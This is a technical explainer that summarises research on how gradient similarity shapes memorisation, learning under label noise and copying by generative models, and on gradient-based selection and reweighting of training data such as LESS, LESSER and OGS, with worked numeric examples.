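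An example's score also depends on the rest of the dataset. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, trained networks on the first 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The same images from the first ten classes had higher scores when the network learned more classes. The researchers suggest that learning more classes requires more general features, which fit unusual images less well.

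They also trained a network on ten groups of classes in sequence, with a store of 500 earlier images for rehearsal. Accuracy on highly memorised images dropped sharply after the network trained on two more groups, but stayed high when it could keep training on all the old data. This makes sense if little else in the later training data supports what the network learned from those images.

### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

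In a dataset with added label noise, researchers know which labels they randomised, so they can measure how much each group contributes to training. Chatterjee split the total gradient g into the sum over pristine examples, gₚ, and the sum over corrupt ones, g꜀:

‖g‖² = g · gₚ + g · g꜀

The left side is proportional to the first-order fall in training loss, so dividing each term on the right by ‖g‖² gives that group's share of the fall.

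Suppose 100 examples each have a gradient of length 1. Any two pristine gradients have a cosine of 0.05, and each corrupt gradient is at right angles to every other gradient.

| Label noise and stage | Pristine term | Corrupt term | Pristine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, start of training | 352.5 | 25 | 93% |
| 25%, once pristine gradients are a tenth as long | 3.5 | 25 | 12% |
| 75%, start of training | 55 | 75 | 42% |

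If the pristine examples are in the majority, even this slight agreement lets them dominate until the network has fitted them. This would produce the crossover that Chatterjee saw on MNIST with 25% and 50% noise.

With 75% noise, the corrupt examples contributed more in total throughout, as expected from the third row. Over the first ten steps, Chatterjee found that the average pristine example contributed more than the average corrupt one, but the difference was "not overwhelmingly" significant. The estimates used only 400 examples and 600 of the network's weights.

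Zielinski and colleagues found the same order of learning on ImageNet. They trained an 18-layer ResNet with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% label noise, and it fitted pristine examples before corrupt ones. It learned the pristine examples more slowly as noise increased, as expected if fewer gradients were adding up. Inception and VGG networks behaved very similarly. Chatterjee and Zielinski later found that, in a ResNet-50 with half of the labels randomised, coherence was higher among pristine examples than among corrupt ones.

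This helps to explain how a network can learn from data in which most labels are wrong. With ten classes and 75% random labels, about 32.5% of the images in a class still have the correct label, while each wrong label appears on only 7.5%, so the largest group of similar images with the same label is the correctly labelled one. The same effect also explains why early stopping works well on noisy data, and why practitioners can often find wrong labels by looking for examples whose loss stays high.

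More noise also slowed the fitting of corrupt examples, which the coherent gradients hypothesis did not clearly predict. Zielinski and colleagues suspected that features learned from pristine examples help the network memorise corrupt ones. To test this, they trained a network on the correct ImageNet labels and then on completely random ones. It reached 90% accuracy on the random labels in 62 passes over the data, compared with 81 for a network with random starting weights.

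This was a single experiment, and the exact difference may not mean much. In the other ImageNet runs, the learning rate dropped tenfold after 60 passes, which usually makes accuracy jump. If this experiment used the same schedule, the pre-trained network crossed 90% just after such a jump. Still, the result suggests that networks memorise partly by reusing features that many examples share.

### Why fitting wrong labels can lower test accuracy

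With the original labels, ImageNet test accuracy rose and then levelled off while the network kept fitting its training data. With label noise, test accuracy peaked and then fell, falling further with more noise. Zielinski and colleagues call the first pattern benign overfitting and the second malignant overfitting. A lack of capacity cannot be the cause, because the same network could fit fully random labels.

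They conjecture that some images from the same class receive the same wrong label by accident, creating false patterns that also affect test images. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class. With 25% noise, each label goes at random to about 320 images from 1,000 classes, and about 41 wrong classes would have two or more images given that label. With 75% noise, about 250 would. This increase fits the larger fall in accuracy.

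A simpler explanation is that one wrong label can cause errors on similar images by itself. A network that learns to call one photograph of a spaniel a "truck" may give the same answer for similar spaniels. Both explanations would also account for why memorising noise images reduced accuracy on photographs so little in the M3 experiments, since no test photograph looks like random pixels. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by assigning wrong labels so that no two similar images share the same one.

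### Easy and hard images

Even without added noise, networks consistently learn some images early and others late. Chatterjee and Zielinski proposed that the images learned early share gradients with many other images. They graded ImageNet images by the method used in the RM3 experiments, with eight ResNet-50 networks that had each reached 50% training accuracy. All eight had learned about 252,000 of the images, and none had learned another 249,000. If each network had learned a random half of the dataset, each group would have contained only about 5,000 images.

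They then made two datasets, each with 500,000 training images and 50,000 test images. "Easy ImageNet" contained images that at least five of the eight networks had learned, and "Hard ImageNet" contained images that at most three had learned. ResNet-50 had higher coherence and a smaller generalisation gap on the easy set, as the hypothesis predicts.

They also used the two sets to test a rival account, in which gradient descent moves from simple functions to more complicated ones. On this account, easy images lie far from the boundaries between classes and hard ones lie close to them, so a network that can classify the hard images should also classify most of the easy ones correctly. However, a network trained on Hard ImageNet classified only 17% of the easy test images correctly, compared with 71% for one trained on Easy ImageNet.

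The result is hard to reconcile with that simple picture of boundaries, but the low score may have other causes. Hard ImageNet probably contains more mislabelled and ambiguous images. Chatterjee and Zielinski also selected images by difficulty alone, so a class with mostly easy images would have few examples in the hard training set. Still, 17% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so the hard images contain many patterns that also apply to easy ones.

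Chatterjee and Zielinski tested whether a network learns easy images faster simply because their gradients are longer, and not because other images help. They trained AlexNet on one image at a time until its loss fell below 0.05. This took an average of 43.12 steps for 500 of the easiest images and 40.76 for 500 of the hardest, and the difference was not statistically significant.

They conclude that an image's difficulty depends only on its relationship to the rest of the training set, not on any intrinsic property. The experiment is evidence against gradient length as the explanation. But a network trained on only one image can learn to give the same answer to every input without using anything in the picture, so the test cannot show whether some images contain features that are harder to extract. Images that were easy for ResNet-50 were also easy for AlexNet, which is compatible with either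 view.

### Cheaper substitutes for the memorisation score

Training thousands of networks is rarely practical, so researchers have looked for quantities that they can record during a single run. Most of these proxies do not compare an example's gradient with those of other examples. They measure how large something is, when the network learns the example, or how curved the loss is:

- **Final loss** is the example's loss at the end of training.
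- **Loss sensitivity** is the size of the loss's response to small changes in the input.
- **Forgetting frequency** is the number of times the network goes from classifying the example correctly to getting it wrong.
- **Cumulative sample loss** adds up the example's loss over all of training. It depends on both size and timing, because an example that the network learns late has a high loss for longer.
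- **Cumulative sample gradient** adds up the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the input.
- **Loss curvature** measures how quickly that input gradient changes around the example. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, average it over training.

An input gradient contains derivatives with respect to the pixels, not the parameters. The dot product of two input gradients therefore does not measure how a training step on one example changes the loss on another.

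*Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these proxies with Feldman and Zhang's scores. The table gives Pearson correlations, which are 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. The figures for cumulative sample gradient come from *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, Paper Notes' summary of a later paper.

| Proxy | CIFAR-100, all images | CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorised | ImageNet, all images | ImageNet, 50,000 most memorised |
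|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Loss sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Forgetting frequency | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Loss curvature | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Cumulative sample loss | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Cumulative sample gradient | 0.72 | – | 0.52 | – |

Cumulative sample loss had the highest correlation in every column, and it requires almost no extra computation because training already computes the losses. The toy problem suggests why it works even though it doesn't measure similarity. With a learning rate of 0.1, each training example's loss adds up to about 2.1 in the "real" version and 10.1 in the "random" one, because in the "real" version the gradient step on each example also lowers the loss on the others. Leaving an example out of training also changes its prediction much less in the "real" version. Learning from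 other examples therefore lowers both an example's cumulative loss and how much its prediction depends on training on that example.

Correlations are much lower among the most memorised images, except for forgetting frequency on ImageNet, whose correlation is weak in both cases. This is partly because these images have similar scores, which leaves little variation to predict. The researchers emphasise cosine similarity, which reaches 0.94 for cumulative sample loss on the 50,000 most memorised ImageNet images, but the correlation for the same images is only 0.21. Two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even if they are nearly unrelated.

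Cumulative sample loss is much better at finding random label errors. In CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels, a mislabelled image had a higher cumulative loss than a correctly labelled one in about 99% of random pairs. Loss curvature did about as well but took 14 times as much computation. In the original dataset, the images with the highest cumulative loss included duplicates with conflicting labels, such as the same picture labelled both "crab" and "spider". The gradients of these duplicates oppose each other, so the network cannot fit both labels.

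The researchers also prove that a group's average cumulative loss limits its average memorisation score. Their main proof assumes uniform stability, which is hard to reconcile with strong memorisation, but a second version instead uses an assumption about generalisation that appears weaker.

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues introduced cumulative sample gradient in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (ICLR 2026). They found that the average input gradient rises and then falls during training, and that it peaks at the same time as the size of the network's weights. Stopping at this peak makes the proxy up to ten times faster to compute than cumulative sample loss, although its correlations in the table are lower.

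Variance of gradients, a related proxy described in the memorisation survey *SoK* (2023), measures how much an example's input gradient fluctuates during training. Its developers regard examples with high variance as atypical and prone to memorisation. The proxy can miss hard examples whose gradients stay large but steady, because their variance is low. Kozal and colleagues instead record only the step after which the network always classifies an example correctly, and report a moderate correlation with the memorisation score.

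Two other proxies use parameter gradients but do not compare examples with one another. The first is an example's TracIn influence on itself, which adds up its squared gradient length, since the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length. Paper Notes lists a correlation of 0.71 for TracIn on CIFAR-100, presumably for this version. The second is the per-example score that Hölzl and colleagues use in gradient-weight alignment.

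A direct test of gradient similarity would compute the average dot product between each example's gradient and those of the other examples early in training, then correlate that average with the memorisation score. The proxies in the table do not show how well the average would predict the score. The test would also miss any long-tail example whose value depends on one very similar example, unless it recorded the largest dot products as well as the average.

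### Text and images copied by generative models

For models that generate text or images, memorisation often means reproducing training data exactly or almost exactly. Language models can retain some sequences after seeing them only once, and a sequence that does not appear memorised at first may become recoverable later in training.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) builds on the idea that one part of a text's gradient improves the model generally and another part memorises the text. Each sequence has its own set of "memorisation neurons", which are active whenever it recurs in training. These neurons receive gradients mainly from that sequence, while shared neurons receive them from all the text. In models with about a billion parameters, the method kept memorised content largely separate without harming general performance, which makes the content easier to remove. The method is more selective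 than suppressing every weak direction, because the model can still fit rare text.

In *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how the rest of the training set affects whether a model copies particular training images. Like the closely related diffusion models, flow-matching models generate images by gradually transforming random noise. The researchers trained flow-matching models on small CIFAR-10 images and counted how many chosen target images the models reproduced at least once. They varied the other images in each target's class but kept the number of copies of the target in the training set the same.

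| Other training images in the target's class | Targets reproduced |
|---|---|
| 25 different images, once each | 86.0% |
| 25 different images, 16 times each | 80.7% |
| 400 different images, once each | 18.0% |

Adding repeats of the same images made little difference, but adding new images sharply reduced copying. To find out why, the researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they saw the targets. The difference between the two models' parameters is the change the targets caused. The researchers then measured how much this change altered the gradient of the other images, and they call this alteration the background gradient response.

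Training on the other images removes the change faster when their loss has higher curvature along it. If that curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, each step on the other images removes about 1% of the change, leaving 37% after 100 steps. With a curvature of 0.2, 82% would remain. At the same starting point, the loss on the 400 different images had higher curvature along the targets' initial gradient direction than the loss on the 25 repeated images.

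The researchers then swapped the responses between the two settings and left the rest of each background gradient unchanged. In the model with repeated images, the share of generated images that copied a target fell from 2.520% to 1.601%. In the model with distinct images, it rose from 0.439% to 1.249%. Each swap closed about 40% of the gap between the models, which is good evidence that the response causes part of the difference.

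Dot products between gradients at a single point in training would not capture this effect, because the other images change what the model has already learned from the target. The effect resembles the contraction in Yang and Chaudhari's equation, where training on the remaining examples reduces the difference between two training runs.

The curvature of the loss with respect to the input also tracks memorisation in diffusion models, but only on average. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on subsets of ImageNet and on photographs of faces. Average curvature on the training images rose with the share of generated images that were copies. On the face data, curvature on held-out images began to diverge from curvature on training images at about the point where copying accelerated. In the ImageNet models,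 held-out loss kept falling even as copying increased, so it could not be used to detect the copying.

Once copying was widespread, however, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model reproduced it. The researchers therefore defined a score closer to Feldman's, the difference in an image's log-probability between models trained with and without it. They show that curvature helps to limit this score, but the curvature must be that of a model trained without the image, which again requires retraining for each example.

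## Selecting training data whose gradients match a target task

The transfer formula predicts how a training step on one example changes the loss on another. It also applies to examples the network has never trained on, so someone with a large pool of candidate examples and a few examples of the target task, called the target set, can estimate which candidates would help most before training on any of them. Most recent work uses this method to choose instruction-response pairs for fine-tuning language models, often with fewer than 100 target examples.

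### From TracIn to a selection rule

TracIn, a method by Garima and colleagues, approximates an ideal measure of influence by adding up gradient dot products over checkpoints. When training uses one example per step, an example's ideal influence is the total fall in test loss over the steps that used it. These ideal influences, summed over all training examples, equal the total fall in test loss over training. On MNIST, the first-order estimate of a step's effect on the loss correlated at 0.978 with the actual effect.

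TracIn was first used to find wrong labels. The researchers mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, giving each image the incorrect label to which a model trained on correct data assigned the highest probability. They then ranked every training image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while the top 20% under each of two other methods contained less than half of them.

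They also noted that the checkpoint formula makes sense for an example outside the training set. It then estimates what would have happened if training had visited that example at each checkpoint. This gives a selection rule:

score = sum over checkpoints of η × (g · t)

Here g is the candidate's gradient at the checkpoint, t is the average gradient of the target set and η is the learning rate. The rule keeps the candidates with the highest scores. This is circular, because computing the scores requires checkpoints that already depend on the choice of training data.

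### How LESS works

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, developed the best-known version of this rule for language models. It has six steps:

1. **Warm-up.** Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes and save a checkpoint after each. This avoids the circularity, since the checkpoints no longer depend on the final selection.
2. **Low-rank adapters.** Freeze the original weights and train only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. For Llama-2-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, this leaves 135 million trainable parameters.
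3. **Adam correction.** Replace each candidate's gradient with the update that the Adam optimiser would make for it. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, so parameters with small gradients can move as far as those with large ones. The running averages come from the warm-up.
4. **Random projection.** Shrink every vector to 8,192 numbers.
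5. **Scoring.** Compute the cosine between the candidate's update and the average target gradient, and add up the results over the four checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. If the target has several subtasks, such as different languages, use the candidate's highest score on any of them.
6. **Selection.** Train the model on the top 5% of the pool.

The warm-up seems to matter most. On average over three benchmarks, Llama-2-7B scored 49.3 with LESS and 46.0 with random selection. LESS scored 46.2 when it used gradients from the original model, without the warm-up, though this version also lacked the Adam correction. With a single warm-up checkpoint, LESS scored 47.8. In a separate comparison that used the whole pool for the warm-up, the Adam correction raised the average from 49.7 to 50.5. Shrinking the vectors further, to 1,024 numbers, lowered the score by a little over a point.

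### Dot product or cosine

LESS uses cosines because dot products favour short responses. The loss on a response is an average over its tokens (words or parts of words), so its gradient is an average of token gradients, which cancel more as their number grows. If the token gradients were unrelated and equally long, the length of their average would be proportional to 1/√T for T tokens. Responses averaged 31 tokens in one part of Xia and colleagues' pool and 213 in another, so on that assumption gradients in the first part would be about 2.6 times as long. Xia and colleagues found that this preference for short responses clearly reduced performance. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats a related warning, that a few outliers with very large gradients can have too much influence.

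Suppose the target gradient is (3, 4) and there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Gradient | Dot product with target | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 0) | 24 | 0.60 |
| B | (1, 1) | 7 | 0.99 |
| C | (−4, 6) | 12 | 0.33 |

The dot product ranks the examples A, C, B, and the cosine ranks them B, A, C. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the dot product gives the right ranking. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on A lowers the target loss by 0.24 and a step on B by only 0.07. But the step on A also moves the parameters a long way in a direction that doesn't help the target. About 3.4 steps on B would lower the target loss as much, while moving the parameters only about a ninth as far in directions that don't help. The cosine ranks B first because it reflects this efficiency, but it ignores how much the model still has to learn from each example.

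### The original results

Xia and colleagues used a pool of about 270,000 examples and three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, TyDiQA has questions about passages in various languages, and BBH has difficult reasoning problems. The target sets contained 285 examples for MMLU, 9 for TyDiQA and 69 for BBH.

| Model and benchmark | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Whole pool |
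|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, TyDiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, TyDiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B, TyDiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
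| Mistral-7B, BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine rows, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the whole pool in five. But on MMLU, the two stronger models did best with no fine-tuning, so even training on LESS's selection from this pool lowered their scores.

Data selected with Llama-2-7B also worked well for the other two models, but selection did not transfer between every pair of models. Llama-2-7B scored between 48.7 and 53.0 on TyDiQA when trained on data selected with each of three small Pythia models, compared with 52.7 for random data.

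Xia and colleagues also compared the examples that different methods chose for a Bengali question about a passage. Methods based on word matching and hidden states (a model's internal activations) chose Bengali examples of other tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS chose an English example of answering a question from a passage. They interpret this as LESS matching the type of reasoning. It also fits the finding that gradients depend more on an example's format than on its subject matter.

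### Comparisons with hidden states and random selection

Hidden states take much less compute than gradients because they need only a forward pass, in which the model processes the text, while gradients normally also need a backward pass. Xia and colleagues tested selection using only the hidden state of each example's last token, and it did worse than random selection. A later method, RDS+, averages the hidden states of all the tokens.

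Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, compared LESS's gradients, RDS+ and text embeddings from a separate model under the same "round-robin" selection rule, which goes through the target examples in turn and picks the most similar remaining candidate for each. They used each measure to rank the Tulu V2 pool by similarity to the target, split the ranking into ten parts, and trained Llama-2-7B separately on 500 examples from each part. With LESS's gradients, training on more similar data reliably gave a lower loss on the target set. The other two measures showed little or no such relationship.

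This is good evidence for the transfer formula but weaker evidence that selection helps with new questions, because the researchers measured the loss on the same few examples that defined the target. For GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, they used only eight. So few examples also give an uncertain estimate of the target direction. If a task's gradients were equally long and had an average cosine of 0.05 with one another, the mean of eight would have a cosine of about 0.54 with the task's true mean gradient, compared with about 0.92 for the mean of 100.

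With Llama-2-7B, LESS's gradients did best on three of the five benchmark tasks. RDS+ did best on GSM8K, and random selection was competitive on programming problems. RDS+ and text embeddings matched or beat LESS on a second data pool, Dolci Instruct. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the pool as well as the task.

### Gradients from the output layer alone

*LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, October 2026) replaces LESS's gradients with those of the output layer only. These can be computed from the prediction errors and the final hidden states, so they need only a forward pass. LESSER also skips the warm-up and uses the original model.

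The test was repeated with ten parts of the pool. On Llama-2-7B, the mean Spearman (rank) correlation between a part's distance from the target and its target loss was 0.86, close to the figure for LESS and far above that for RDS+. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 combinations of four models and five tasks.

They then compared benchmark scores after selecting 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from 197,196 in Tulu V2. These are some of the results, averaged over three training runs:

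| Model and task | Examples selected | LESSER | LESS | RDS+ | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TyDiQA | 1,000 | 50.2 | 54.6 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, TyDiQA | 10,000 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 50.7 | 52.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 1,000 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 22.2 | 15.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 22.2 | 22.6 | 24.2 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, TyDiQA | 1,000 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, TyDiQA | 10,000 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 70.8 | 70.7 |
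| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 1,000 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 78.7 | 80.7 | 79.2 | 79.7 |

On TyDiQA, one of the two gradient methods performed best for every model and budget. RDS+ usually performed best on GSM8K, except with Qwen3-4B, where random selection was best at the two smaller budgets. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, all four methods were within 1.3 points of each other at budgets of 5,000 or more.

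The advantage of careful selection shrinks as the budget grows. Averaged over all 20 combinations, LESS's lead over random selection fell from 2.8 points with 1,000 examples to 1.0 with 10,000, and LESSER's fell from 2.7 to 0.7. Part of the lead at small budgets comes from a few training runs on randomly selected data that went badly. On Qwen3-4B, one of the newer models, LESS's average lead was about one point or less at every budget.

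LESSER and LESS had similar scores even though they chose mostly different data. When each selected 5,000 examples for Llama-2-7B, only about 7% of their selections overlapped, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Their batch gradients, however, pointed in similar directions. With the average gradient of a random batch subtracted, gradients from the two methods had a median cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.53 between two LESS batches and 0.03 between LESS and RDS+.

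Of the three candidates above, A and C sum to (4, 6), which has a cosine of 0.98 with B, so training on A and C together moves the model in nearly the same direction as training on B. Last-layer gradients can therefore work for selecting a batch even if, as earlier studies found, they are unreliable for tracing a prediction back to individual examples. But the comparison with LESS does not isolate the effect of the layer, because LESS also used warm-up checkpoints and the Adam correction.

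Zhang, Wong and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from rewards. They replaced the rewards for half of the candidate problems with coin flips, then used gradients to select a quarter of the problems. Of the selected problems, 29.7% had corrupted rewards when they used output-layer gradients and 27.3% when they used full gradients, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

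### Cutting the cost

Computing gradients for a large pool takes a lot of processing. Zhang, Wong and colleagues estimate that LESS needs 56 hours on one A100 graphics processor to process Tulu V2 with Llama-2-7B, while LESSER needs about three. By their operation counts, LESS's gradient computation takes about 1.6 times as much work as training on the whole pool for two passes, and LESSER's takes about a sixth as much. LESS therefore saves computation only if the stored gradients are used for several targets or several rounds of training. It might still be worthwhile if the selected data gives a better model than the whole pool.

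Another option is to score only part of the pool. *ClusterUCB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) grouped candidates with similar gradients into 150 clusters and sampled from the clusters most likely to contain high scorers. It ranked clusters by the mean of the scores seen so far plus one standard deviation. A cluster with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.03 would rank above one with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, because it is more likely to contain very high scores.

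Scoring 20% of the pool this way gave Llama-2-7B an average of 36.8 on four benchmarks, compared with 36.3 for full LESS, 34.6 for LESS applied to a random 20%, and 32.5 for random selection. The clustering also needs one gradient for every candidate, so the total falls only from four gradients per candidate to about 1.8.

### Scores that go out of date

A score describes the model at particular checkpoints, so it becomes less accurate as the model changes. One remedy is to select new data during training. Wang and colleagues tested a method called Dynamic, which selects new data at the start of each of four passes. Dynamic averaged 38.0, which was 1.7 points higher than LESS, and most of the improvement came from TyDiQA.

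Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing LESS, Selecting Better*, measured how quickly gradients go out of date. They compared candidate gradients from step 80 of a warm-up run with new ones from step 120, using new target gradients in both cases. The two rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, but selecting the top 10% with the old gradients still missed 10% to 22% of the examples selected with the new ones. Small changes in score matter most near the cutoff. After 240 steps, selection with the old gradients missed 31%. With gradients from step 40, it missed about 40% after 80 steps, probably because the model changes quickly at the start of fine-tuning.

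One solution is to rank the pool with old gradients and recompute gradients for only the top 30%. This recovered the exact top 10% in all seven settings tested, and computing gradients for these candidates was about 3.5 times faster than for the whole pool. The method needs one full set of gradients first, so it saves time only when selection is repeated. The correlation between old and new scores for the recomputed examples also indicates when the old gradients have become unreliable.

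### Near-duplicates and narrow selections

Both the dot product and the cosine score each candidate on its own. As Xia and colleagues acknowledge, two copies of an example receive the same high score, as if the second would help as much as the first. Ranking candidates individually can also miss good combinations. Among the three candidates above, A and B have the highest cosines, but their sum has a cosine of only 0.68 with the target. Even though C has the lowest cosine of the three, the sum of A and C has a cosine of 0.998 because their unhelpful components cancel.

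Su and colleagues found a severe case of narrow selection. Their pool had 5,000 training problems from GSM8K and 5,000 general instructions, and the target was GSM8K. The 1,000 highest-scoring examples were all GSM8K problems with short prompts. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| How the 1,000 examples were selected | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Highest scores | 26.3 |
| At random | 38.9 |
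| Highest scores within quotas, new gradients | 55.3 |
| Highest scores within quotas, only the top 30% recomputed | 51.0 |

The quotas required half of the examples to come from each source, spread over four ranges of prompt length. Perhaps surprisingly, replacing half of the mathematics problems with general instructions improved the mathematics scores. All these scores are lower than published results for the original model, so the differences may partly reflect how much each selection damaged abilities the model already had. The scores are also noisy, since retraining on the same selection changed accuracy by up to 8.9 points.

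Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, encountered redundancy in a different setting, while looking for data that could replace a fine-tuned model's unknown training set. Instead of a target set, they used the change in the model's weights during fine-tuning as the target direction. For a model that sorts news into four topics, they selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on them. Accuracy was 48% with the highest-scoring passages, 66% with random ones, and 80% with passages chosen one at a time to improve the total gradient. Requiring equal numbers from each topic raised the accuracy of the highest-scoring selection only to 61%, so unequal topics explained only part of the problem.

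The written objective is the dot product of the target direction with the sum of the selected gradients. This equals the sum of the separate dot products, so choosing passages one at a time would give the same selection as ranking them individually. The objective therefore does not explain why choosing them one at a time works better. The improvement presumably comes from an implementation detail, such as normalising the running total.

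Nayak and colleagues found that LESS's original selection rule, which ranks candidates by their highest similarity to any target example, often did worse than other rules using the same gradients. The round-robin rule tended to do best at small budgets, while rules that spread the selection across the whole target set had a modest advantage at larger ones.

### Harm to general abilities

Training on a candidate example can improve the model on the target task and still make it worse at other tasks. The transfer formula predicts this when the candidate's gradient has a negative dot product with the gradient for those other tasks, a condition LESS does not check for.

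Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*, therefore add a second reference direction, the average gradient a of 300 to 500 general examples. Their method, OGS, prefers candidates with high orthogonality:

orthogonality = 1 − |cosine of g and a|

They compute these gradients on a smaller model from the same family to reduce computation. The table shows average scores after training on medical, legal and financial data, first on tests in those domains and then on general tests. Every method except the last used 10% of the data. GrADS selects data by gradient size.

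| Selection | Llama-3.1-8B, domain | Llama-3.1-8B, general | Qwen3-8B, domain | Qwen3-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.9 | 59.0 | 51.9 | 69.1 |
| LESS | 55.3 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 64.6 |
| GrADS | 55.8 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 70.5 |
| OGS | 57.9 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| All the data | 61.6 | 53.1 | 66.0 | 60.3 |

LESS improved domain scores but scored below random selection on the general tests. Zhang, Tian and colleagues attribute this to its focus on similarity. But compared with random selection, LESS lost 0.46 general points for each domain point it gained on Llama and 0.63 on Qwen, almost the same as training on all the data (0.43 and 0.62). LESS may simply have taught the models more about the domain, with the usual amount of forgetting.

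OGS did better on both kinds of test, though orthogonality may not be the only reason. OGS also mixes general examples into training, and its reference set includes problems from two of the three general benchmarks. The absolute value in the formula is also a weakness, because a candidate whose cosine with the general gradient is 0.5 gets the same orthogonality as one whose cosine is −0.5, although the first should improve general abilities and the second should harm them.

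*Learn More, Forget Less* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) introduced GrADS, which selects examples whose gradients have the most common sizes and leaves out those that seem too easy or too noisy. It does not use gradient alignment. In tests on three models and three domains, with half of the data selected, GrADS beat LESS in 22 of 27 comparisons of answer quality, mostly by small margins. The whole pool already came from the target domain, so matching gradients to a target probably helped less.

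### Lower loss without better answers

Gradient selection chooses training data to reduce the loss on the target set, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the reference answers. Benchmarks usually score the answers the model generates, so the loss can improve while the benchmark score gets worse, or the reverse.

Suppose a reference solution has 40 tokens, 39 for the wording and one for the final number, each with a loss of 1. Training then lowers the loss on each wording token to 0.8 but raises the loss on the number to 1.5. The average loss falls from 1 to 0.82, while the probability of the correct number falls from 37% to 22%.

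Nayak and colleagues found a similar mismatch between target loss and benchmark scores on Llama-2-7B. Training on the 500 examples closest to the target by LESS's gradients gave a much lower target loss than training on the 500 closest by text embeddings, but the embeddings gave better benchmark scores on four of the five tasks. LESS's similarity also predicted benchmark scores less consistently for newer models and for the Dolci pool, although it still predicted the loss well.

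Format can also cause large differences. When Zhang, Wong and colleagues tested models on MMLU-Pro without example questions in the prompt, many fine-tuned models did not answer in the expected format, so the scores depended mainly on formatting. They switched to prompts with five solved examples and retrained the models for every method in the comparison.

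## Weighting examples during training and choosing representative subsets

LESS scores its candidates before the main training run. Another approach compares gradients at every step and gives more weight to the examples that help most then. Gradients can also be used to find a small subset of the data that trains the network in nearly the same way as the whole dataset.

### Weighting a batch by its agreement with clean data

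Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, developed a weighting method for training sets with wrong labels or very rare classes. It needs a small clean set, meaning examples with reliable labels and a fair mix of classes. Let t be the average gradient on the clean set. If a training step gives weight wᵢ to example i, the loss on the clean set changes, to first order, by

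−η × (w₁ g₁·t + w₂ g₂·t + …)

The method sets each example's weight to the dot product of its gradient with t, replaces negative values with 0, and scales the weights to sum to 1. It rules out negative weights because they would raise the loss on those examples, which can make training unstable.

Suppose t = (1, 1) and a batch has four examples, one of them mislabelled:

| Example | Gradient | Dot product with t | Weight |
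|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 4) | 12 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (2, 4) | 6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | (5, −3) | 2 | 0.1 |
| 4 (wrong label) | (−6, −3) | −9 | 0 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, a step along the average gradient, (2.25, 0.5), would lower the clean loss by 0.0275, while a step along the weighted gradient, (5.9, 3.3), would lower it by 0.092. Much of the difference is because the weighted step is about three times as long, but it is also better aligned with t, with a cosine of 0.96 instead of 0.84.

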